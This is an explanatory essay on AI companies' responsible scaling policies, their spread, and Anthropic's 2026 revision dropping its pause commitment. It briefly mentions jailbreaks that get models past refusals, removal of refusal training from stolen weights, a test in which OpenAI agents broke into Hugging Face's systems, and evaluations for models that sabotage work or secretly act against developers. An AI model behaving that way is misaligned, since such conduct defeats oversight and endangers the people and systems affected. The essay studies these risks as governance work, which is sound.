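# The wider effects of responsible scaling policies, and how to study whether they reduce risk

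## What is a responsible scaling policy, and how was it meant to affect the wider world?

A responsible scaling policy is a public document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will apply once a model has them. "Scaling" means making models more capable, through either more computing power or better training methods. The policies address extreme dangers, such as a chatbot that can coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. In the first such policy, Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, focused on events that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

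Companies use different names for these policies. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

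These policies began as voluntary documents. Each company writes its own policy, runs its own tests and can change the text, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic's policy doesn't require rivals or governments to do anything, but the people who designed the first policies were counting on them to respond.

### The parts of a policy

A policy starts from a threat, meaning a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe. The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that path becomes possible, and uses tests to measure how close a model is to it. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company must have safeguards ready, such as filters against misuse or security against theft. The policy also states what the company will do if the safeguards are not ready, which is usually to delay the release or stop training.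 People in the field call this an if-then commitment.

METR's original proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), also had a part on accountability. Outsiders should be able to check that the company is keeping its promises and to notice if it changes them hastily. Actual policies do not always include every part. All twelve policies in METR's comparison describe safeguards on release, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight contain conditions for halting development.

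### One commitment, step by step

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, worked through a full example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He wrote the example from scratch to keep out the commercial and legal considerations that shape a company's own policy.

In his example, the threat is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, but many more could make one if a model could coach anyone through the work. Karnofsky set the threshold where a model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Below that threshold, the company has to do little beyond the testing.

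Nobody can test for this ability directly. The ideal experiment would recruit capable people with no relevant training, give some of them the model, ask everyone to make and release a weapon, and compare the two groups. Karnofsky listed more practical substitutes. Researchers can set volunteers laboratory tasks that pose the same difficulties with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play a future model over chat, see where advice helps most, and build automatic tests from the transcripts. The simplest option, and the usual one in 2024, is to ask the model biology and chemistry questions that are strictly easier to answer than coaching a real attempt would be.

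A model that does badly on easy tests is unlikely to make a competent weapons adviser. A good score does not show that a model would make one, because the model might have memorised similar questions during training. Even a bad score can mislead if the testers did not try hard enough to get the model's best work. A company can therefore leave a safety margin by acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

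Once a model has the ability, the company must meet two conditions. It may release the model only in a form that would reliably keep a determined person from getting such advice. And it may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 that certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, could still get a model to help with nearly anything. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training altogether. To judge the first condition, a company can have a red team of testers try to extract the forbidden advice, and accept the safeguard only if they fail.

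If the company cannot meet these conditions, it should not release or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky added that this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear, before the model reaches the threshold.

The thresholds companies have adopted resemble this one. In the versions that METR compared in 2025, Anthropic set its threshold at significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining such weapons and using them. OpenAI set its "High" threshold at meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. The choice of baseline matters because a company that could include its rivals' chatbots could always find that its own model adds little. OpenAI's fixed date rules out that argument. Anthropic did so explicitly in its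 first RSP, with a footnote that excluded other companies' language models from the comparison.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the novice threshold almost unchanged. The safeguards for that threshold include automated filters on conversations about weapons, exemptions for vetted users, and bounties for people who report jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's levels and its test schedule

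Anthropic originally grouped its thresholds and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered clearly harmless systems, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above for later, but promised to define each level before it first trained models at the level below.

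A model in training can cross a threshold between two tests, so Anthropic built in a margin. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods, and every three months to catch later refinements. It also aimed to have the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which real danger would begin. A model that narrowly avoids the trigger at one test could then increase its effective compute fourfold before the next and still be at only about two-thirds of the danger level. This depends on Anthropic being able to estimate the factor of six.

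If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and call in its chief executive and its head of information security, among others, to decide whether to delete the weights.

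### Where the idea came from

In 2023 METR was still called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a research group that Paul Christiano founded. METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content. Anthropic drew on the group's advice for version 1.0 of its RSP, which took effect on 19 September 2023. METR posted its general proposal a week later.

METR wanted a policy that people could accept even if they disagreed about the danger. Development would halt when the dangerous ability appeared, to address the concerns of people who expect catastrophe, but those who think the worry is premature could carry on until then. METR acknowledged that this arrangement depends on accurate tests and warned that the science of such tests was very new.

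METR also saw the policies as practice for regulation. It hoped that several developers would adopt policies within months, that outsiders would compare and criticise them, and that the companies would work out the practical details by running the tests. Regulators would then have working procedures to start from and experienced people to hire. Some readers worried that METR was offering company promises in place of law. In response, METR revised the opening of its post in October 2023, and the revised text says that voluntary commitments will not be enough.

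### The effects its authors hoped for

Under the heading "theory of change", Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it hoped the RSP would work. It wrote the list two and a half years after adopting the policy, in the post announcing version 3.0, so the 2023 documents are a useful check on it.

The first item on the list is an effect inside the company, which Anthropic calls an internal forcing function. If staff cannot train or launch a model until a safeguard exists, they have a reason to put the safeguard ahead of other projects.

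Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", in which its announcement would encourage other developers to introduce similar policies, and these would become industry standards or inform laws. When it announced its policy in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that if the leading developers all adopted its system, competition might push them into solving safety problems. Under that system, a company must build the required safeguards before it can train its next model, so companies competing to train new models would have to build them. An Anthropic employee who introduced *Dario Amodei's Prepared Remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, a speech by the company's chief executive, extended the hope to countries, which could build on one another's ideas as companies do.

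Anthropic also expected the thresholds to create more agreement about risk. When one of its models reached an important threshold, the company would apply the safeguards itself, then take its evidence to other companies and governments and urge them to act too.

The last item concerns the higher levels, where some safeguards, such as making a model robust against misuse by states, would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic hoped that by the time it needed these safeguards, the world would see the danger clearly and governments would help. This depends heavily on the previous step, because governments would have little reason to help unless the evidence had persuaded them.

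Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has written that the policies had three goals. The first was to create forcing functions that would make developers work on safeguards with urgency. He expected a company that had publicly described what safe development takes to try to avoid the embarrassment of falling short. The second was to provide a testbed for practices that could feed into regulation. Company practice would be a floor for the law if political will turned out strong, and might be the best on offer if it turned out weak. The third was to create common knowledge about how dangerous AI systems were becoming and what might be done about it. He wrote that neither of the first two goals needed ironclad promises.

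### Was a pause part of the plan?

Karnofsky also said that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development without regulation was not a core goal of the policies. He recalled that many people in 2023 assumed it was, and criticised the policies as unrealistic for that reason.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) committed the company, in bold type, to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Outsiders also read the policy as a commitment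 to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, describes the first version that way, and an early commentary, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments" as an alternative name. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for this impression.

Some of this disagreement is about who would pause. Anthropic made a promise about its own models, while Karnofsky denied that anyone had planned for the whole industry to stop voluntarily. But he has also written that he never wanted careful companies to slow down alone, and the 2023 documents are mixed on that point. METR warned that the policies could raise risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested a competitor clause, which would let a company keep scaling in some such cases if it openly said that this was no longer safe. Yet METR also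 wrote that a policy might require an indefinite pause for the most extreme capabilities. Anthropic's first version had a narrower exception than METR's, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

People who took the policies as promises to stop will judge their success by whether anyone pauses, but on Karnofsky's account a policy could achieve all its main goals without a pause.

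### From a text to a lower risk

All these hopes follow roughly the same causal chain:

text → company conduct → conduct of others and law → level of risk

Each step in the causal chain needs its own evidence, including the step from a policy's text to the company's conduct. By Anthropic's own description, the ASL-2 measures in its first policy were standards it already followed, and they overlapped heavily with promises it had made to the White House that July. We could learn nothing about the RSP's effect from perfect compliance with those measures, because the company would have taken them anyway. The ASL-3 measures are a better test because they called for new research and engineering, but one still has to ask what Anthropic would have built without the policy.

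Even if the policy changed Anthropic's conduct, other developers might ignore it, or publish similar documents for reasons unrelated to it, such as pressure from the same government or customers. They might also copy the thresholds, which cost little to write down, without building the safeguards, which are far more expensive.

The order is not fixed either. A legislature can borrow wording from a policy that the company itself follows badly, and Karnofsky expected companies' public support for a safeguard to have some influence on policy even before they practised it. So a failure at the second link does not prove a failure at the third.

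The last arrow is the hardest to establish. Tests can miss an ability, safeguards can fail against a skilled attacker, and harm can come from a threat that nobody listed. Other developers can also be less careful. If five companies have models that could coach a novice through making a weapon, and only four reliably block such requests, an attacker can use the fifth company's model. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic makes the related argument that the overall risk depends on many developers, and that if careful ones stop while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. In that case, a policy could change the careful companies' conduct as intended and the world could still be less safe.

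## Did other developers follow?

OpenAI was the first to follow. It published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy took effect, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to METR, another four had signed by December 2025.

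Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to state which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level of risk. If it couldn't keep a model below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy it. The commitments were voluntary, and a company that broke them risked little beyond criticism.

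Most of the policies date from after this promise. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three. By 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit opened, METR had listed policies from at least eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42. METR's December 2025 list also includes Cohere from Canada, Naver from South Korea, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models.

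That makes twelve companies, though the count is a year old. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish such a framework, so a new name on the list no longer shows that a company chose to follow another developer's example.

### Developers without a policy

Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not kept the promise by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI in China. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

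None of the three Chinese signatories had a policy. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, did not sign the commitments at Seoul and are not on METR's list either.

Chinese companies have made promises through a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In December 2024 seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments. They promised to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An update in July 2025 added a promise to look harder at misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. The promises quoted in the paper are general, not if-then commitments.

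The closest Chinese counterpart to a responsible scaling policy is a framework published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It sets "yellow lines" and "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight before work continues. If it crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it. The two organisations wrote the framework as an example for companies to adopt. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such policies compulsory. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell what it would do if a model had these abilities.

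### What spread and what did not

METR compared the twelve policies on nine elements. In the table, "full elicitation" means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can during tests.

| Element | Policies with it (of 12) | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | – |
| Accountability measures | 12 | – |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | – |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
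| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Schedule for tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The policies of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) had all nine elements, while Cohere's had four. The elements that every company adopted are the easiest to promise, since any company can say that it will protect its products and revise its documents. Fewer companies, eight in all, set conditions for halting development. One of them, Anthropic, dropped its pause commitment two months after METR's comparison.

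The companies' policies also cover different threats. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common, but Meta's policy leaves out automated research, and Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation and models that work against their developers. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are real harms, but they are very different from the catastrophes that the first policies addressed.

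Even when companies name the same threat, they set different thresholds for it. For biological weapons, Magic's threshold is a model that lets a non-expert synthesise a viable pandemic agent. G42's is a model that helps someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon. Google DeepMind's is a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI, and it specifies no level of education. A model could reach G42's threshold but not Magic's, because helping to develop a weapon takes less capability than enabling a novice to make a pandemic agent. Statements that a model is "below the threshold" therefore can't be compared across companies.

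Some safeguards have spread as well. Anthropic says that other companies now run filters for bioweapons content similar to its own. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is how an if-then commitment should work. But the best practices have not spread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of all twelve policies, found that a hypothetical company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

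### Did Anthropic's policy cause the spread?

Anthropic says that its policy encouraged other developers to adopt similar standards, citing the broadly similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "within a few months". OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its own after eight months, days before the Seoul summit. Anthropic did come first, as its claim requires, but other events in those eight months may also have influenced these frameworks.

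The companies may have had the same adviser, in which case they could have ended up with similar policies without copying each other. METR had advised Anthropic and was also in contact with OpenAI. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude, in partnership with their developers, from March 2023, six months before any company had a policy. METR also writes example policies and offers to advise any developer considering one. The evaluation only establishes contact, however, since METR could have tested GPT-4 without having any part in OpenAI's policy.

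Government pressure best explains why the later adopters wrote policies. In the autumn of 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish statements on their safety practices, including "responsible capability scaling", before its summit at Bletchley Park. At the Seoul summit, companies then promised to publish policies by a deadline. When that deadline came, METR's list of companies with policies included at least five that were not in its August 2024 comparison. All twelve companies with a policy signed the Seoul commitments. Some of this overlap is selection, because a company that wants a policy anyway will readily promise one. Still, it's hard to see why Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, G42 and xAI would all have finished by the same month if they were mainly reacting to a document from September 2023.

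Anthropic may still have influenced other developers through the summits. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, presented the policy to the governments at Bletchley, and the promise they obtained in Seoul has the same basic structure. If officials took that structure from Anthropic or METR, Anthropic's policy helped shape Meta's even if nobody at Meta read it.

The wording of the policies suggests that companies borrowed from one another, and not always directly from Anthropic. No other company on METR's list calls its document a responsible scaling policy, while seven of the twelve have "frontier" in the title. Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI also uses "High" and "Critical" for its thresholds. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". The one close match with Anthropic is that OpenAI also defines the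 novice in its weapons thresholds as someone with a basic technical background. Either company could have borrowed the phrase from the other, or both could have taken it from the same experts. Companies have a reason to avoid a rival's brand names, so different labels are weak evidence against imitation.

Expected regulation probably influenced the revisions more than the first versions. At least eight companies had published frameworks before the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025 and California's law was signed that September. Companies can, however, act on a law they expect. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, and by the second half of that year companies had actual regulatory texts to work from.

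The last explanation is that developers independently saw the same dangers in the same technology. China offers some support for this. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and official guidance there covers both weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. But the Chinese work had links to work elsewhere. The Shanghai framework uses LAB-Bench, a public biology test that Anthropic has also used, and a government-affiliated institute in Beijing cited the frameworks of major AI developers in a November 2025 report. The pattern of adoption also doesn't fit this explanation. If companies wrote policies because their own models were becoming dangerous, DeepSeek should have had one before Naver or Cohere.

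Anthropic's direct influence is most plausible for OpenAI, which published its framework soon after Anthropic's policy and competed with Anthropic for staff and customers. For most of the others, the Seoul summit is the more likely immediate cause. Comparing dates and wording can't add much more evidence, but testimony from the people who drafted OpenAI's framework in late 2023 could, especially if they said what they would have written without Anthropic's example.

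### How a race to the top is supposed to work

The simplest way for safeguards to spread is imitation. A company publishes a method, such as a filter for dangerous requests, and others use it because that is cheaper than inventing their own. Imitation requires no pressure, but it works best for safeguards that cost little to run.

Recruitment adds some pressure to follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the people Anthropic hired came because of one of its responsible practices. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that they did so because of the practice. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

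The mechanism makes sense in a field where companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one, and it is easier for a company to become interested in a practice than to fund it. The AI blogger thezvi generally likes the idea but warns that Anthropic's rivals may get an exaggerated idea of what candidates care about, because people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for.

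Anthropic's 2026 policy also has a clause that commits the company to match a competitor's safeguards if they are better than its own. If every developer had such a clause, an improvement at one company would oblige all the rest to improve. The clause has no effect, though, while all developers are equally lax. It also relies on Anthropic being able to see its competitors' safeguards and being willing to admit when they are better.

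### The evaluator pledge of September 2026

A recent case is a clearer example of one developer following another. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would work inside the company, check whether it kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Two months earlier, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

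Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day, calling the commitment a great idea and writing "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). One has to infer influence in 2023 from dates, but Altman named both the leader and the practice he was following. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already described its work with outside testers, so the new part of Altman's commitment was the employee-like access.

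Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it. The choice was awkward because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. On 15 October Anthropic announced a second arrangement, with METR, which does not accept payment for its assessments. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

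On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four are credible evaluators, and the work is useful. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. But the agreements are narrower than what Altman promised. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a main purpose of the original proposal.

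Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the published terms support what he said about access. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

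OpenAI matched the pledge within hours and had carried out part of it two months later. But Anthropic's influence on that part may have been smaller than the September exchange suggests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI's announcement tied the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that several AI companies had signed in late September. OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure over the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's example can explain why Altman used the words "employee-like access", but the accord and the public pressure explain at least as well why OpenAI let anyone in.

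### Does setting an example speed up rivals?

A company that wants other developers to copy its safeguards needs their attention, and developers pay the most attention to companies with excellent models. But building excellent models pressures rivals to build better ones sooner, which leaves both the rivals and the company itself less time to make their models safe.

Amodei accepts that a race to the top works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He replies that Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly, but well enough for its record to justify the strategy. He says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what it thought was right. He also considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. On that view, the race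 would continue without Anthropic, with one fewer careful company in it.

thezvi is not persuaded. He thinks Anthropic induces others to race towards both superintelligence and better safety, and that the safety at the "top" is still badly inadequate, which makes the exchange a poor one. He also picks up Amodei's own remark that the strategy still works, if less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If second place gives most of the influence, it is hard to justify the extra acceleration that comes from being first.

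Amodei's examples of sacrifice are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of money, but they don't answer the objection that its models push rivals to release dangerous capabilities sooner. Answering it would require knowing how much sooner rivals released those capabilities because of Anthropic, and how much safer they became by copying it. Nobody has a good estimate of the speed-up. The safety gain seems smaller than one would guess from the number of published policies, because governments prompted many of them and the strictest parts spread least.

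## What happens when a developer weakens its policy?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP and dropped its pause commitment, the strictest part of the old policy. Anthropic's policy was supposed to lead other developers to adopt stricter ones, so the revision raised the worry that they would also follow Anthropic in weakening theirs. It also started an argument about how valuable the original commitment had been.

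### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic used to promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards. It has replaced that promise with two lists of safeguards. The first list is what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals. The second is what it thinks all frontier developers would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it can't commit to doing those things alone.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
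|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its existing filters, access controls and security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert-backed teams to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend the existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
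| Sabotage work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities, the monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the model won't do this |
| Fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test the model's behaviour | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own staff and the model itself |

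Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations on known weapons and sabotage. For the most capable models, it says only that it expects to lead the industry and that it can't guarantee safety.

GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place, including the ASL-3 filters and security measures. Anthropic also kept the officer who oversees the policy, the channel for staff to report violations and the yearly outside check on procedure. But it weakened its commitments for future models. Protection against theft by state-level attackers, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, used to be an Anthropic commitment and is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also dropped the requirement that, once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, it produce an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

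Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can speed up research as described in the table's last row. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

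Neither situation covers a strong competitor with worse safeguards. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this the most likely case and presumes Anthropic would proceed. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and described that month's changes as mostly clarifications. The addition is a useful statement of intent, but outsiders could almost never show that the company had broken a promise to consider something.

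Anthropic had loosened the policy before. According to its change log, in October 2024 it dropped the sixfold safety margin in its tests and began testing every six months instead of every three. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below. That May, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that their security measures need not stop sophisticated insiders. Some of these changes had good reasons. Anthropic said, for example, that the three-month schedule had pushed staff to run frequent tests instead of developing better ones. Since a looser policy can correct a mistake, critics of version 3.0 need to show more than that it is less strict.

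### Exceptions for competitors

The pause commitment had never been absolute. METR's 2023 proposal included a competitor clause, but a developer could use it only if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It then had to admit the danger to its employees, its board and the authorities.

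Anthropic's policy at first allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, but version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. According to GovAI, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards, even without an emergency, if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

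Google DeepMind added similar language to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did. This is close to the split that Anthropic made a year later.

OpenAI followed in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's earlier rule had barred releasing any model above "medium" risk. The Decoder reported that the new clause came with the condition that using it should not increase overall risk. That condition is weaker than it sounds, because a company can argue that its model adds little risk once a rival's dangerous model is available.

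As GovAI explains, before version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The safeguards could end up the same under either rule, but under the old one Anthropic would have had to take a visible step to lower them.

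Anthropic kept part of METR's demand for openness. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision to go ahead that the company justifies partly by the risks from other developers. In such cases, the company must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

### Anthropic's reasons

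Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. It argues that stopping would be dangerous if careless developers carried on. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but says it is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic claims that no company could build some of the safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report, which found that Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and probably requires help from the national security community. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting their use so severely that the effect would be similar.

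The RAND finding supports only part of this, because it concerns Level 5, while Anthropic's recommendations for the industry mention Level 4. Karnofsky's account implies that Level 4 may also be too expensive for a company that wants to keep up with its rivals, but that doesn't mean no company could achieve it.

The next argument is that if a company pauses as soon as it can't rule out a danger, it may be unable to convince anyone else that the danger is real. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its model posed little risk of helping novices make weapons. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky expected a pause in these conditions to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals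 raise money and recruit.

Karnofsky argues that the promise was distorting Anthropic's view of its own models. Finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced the company to stop, so he says staff were under enormous pressure to find that it had not. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. Karnofsky led the revision and had reason to make the old policy look bad, but his admission is more credible because it embarrasses the company. The same problem would affect any if-then commitment in which the company does its own testing and stands to lose a lot from a positive result.

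Critics accept the problem but argue, as thezvi reports, that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure a model honestly when a pause depends on the answer, its experiment in governing itself has failed. The obvious remedy would be to have someone else do the measuring. Version 3.0 partly does this by providing for outside reviews, but it requires them only for extremely capable models whose risk assessments Anthropic has heavily redacted.

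### The case against the change

thezvi writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Amodei's own account of why people joined the company makes this plausible. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. But the exception was in a footnote, while the promise was in the opening lines. Someone who took a job on the strength of those lines was not being careless.

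thezvi's main objection to the new text is that nothing in it has to happen before a release. Developers must make a "strong argument" for safety, but Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He notes that even people who trust Anthropic with this may not want OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge themselves in the same way. He also regrets the loss of measures to ensure that Anthropic could afford a pause. Without them, a company might want to stop and find that its finances or its contracts won't allow it.

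Another loss is the public alarm that a pause might have raised. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and might have prompted others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model will not have the same effect. Karnofsky doubts that anyone would have responded if Anthropic had used its exception. He expected other companies to learn from it that they could scrap a commitment without consequences as soon as it became inconvenient. There is no case to support either view, because Anthropic never used the exception.

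Anthropic could still slow down after dropping the promise. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, a decision the company said was unrelated to any safety incident.

In a GovAI commentary written in their own names, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund cautiously sided with Anthropic. They first reacted badly to the revision but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They thought a pause was unlikely in any case, and feared that relying on the exception would tempt the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly, especially since the new public goals and risk assessments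 would show more of the company's reasoning.

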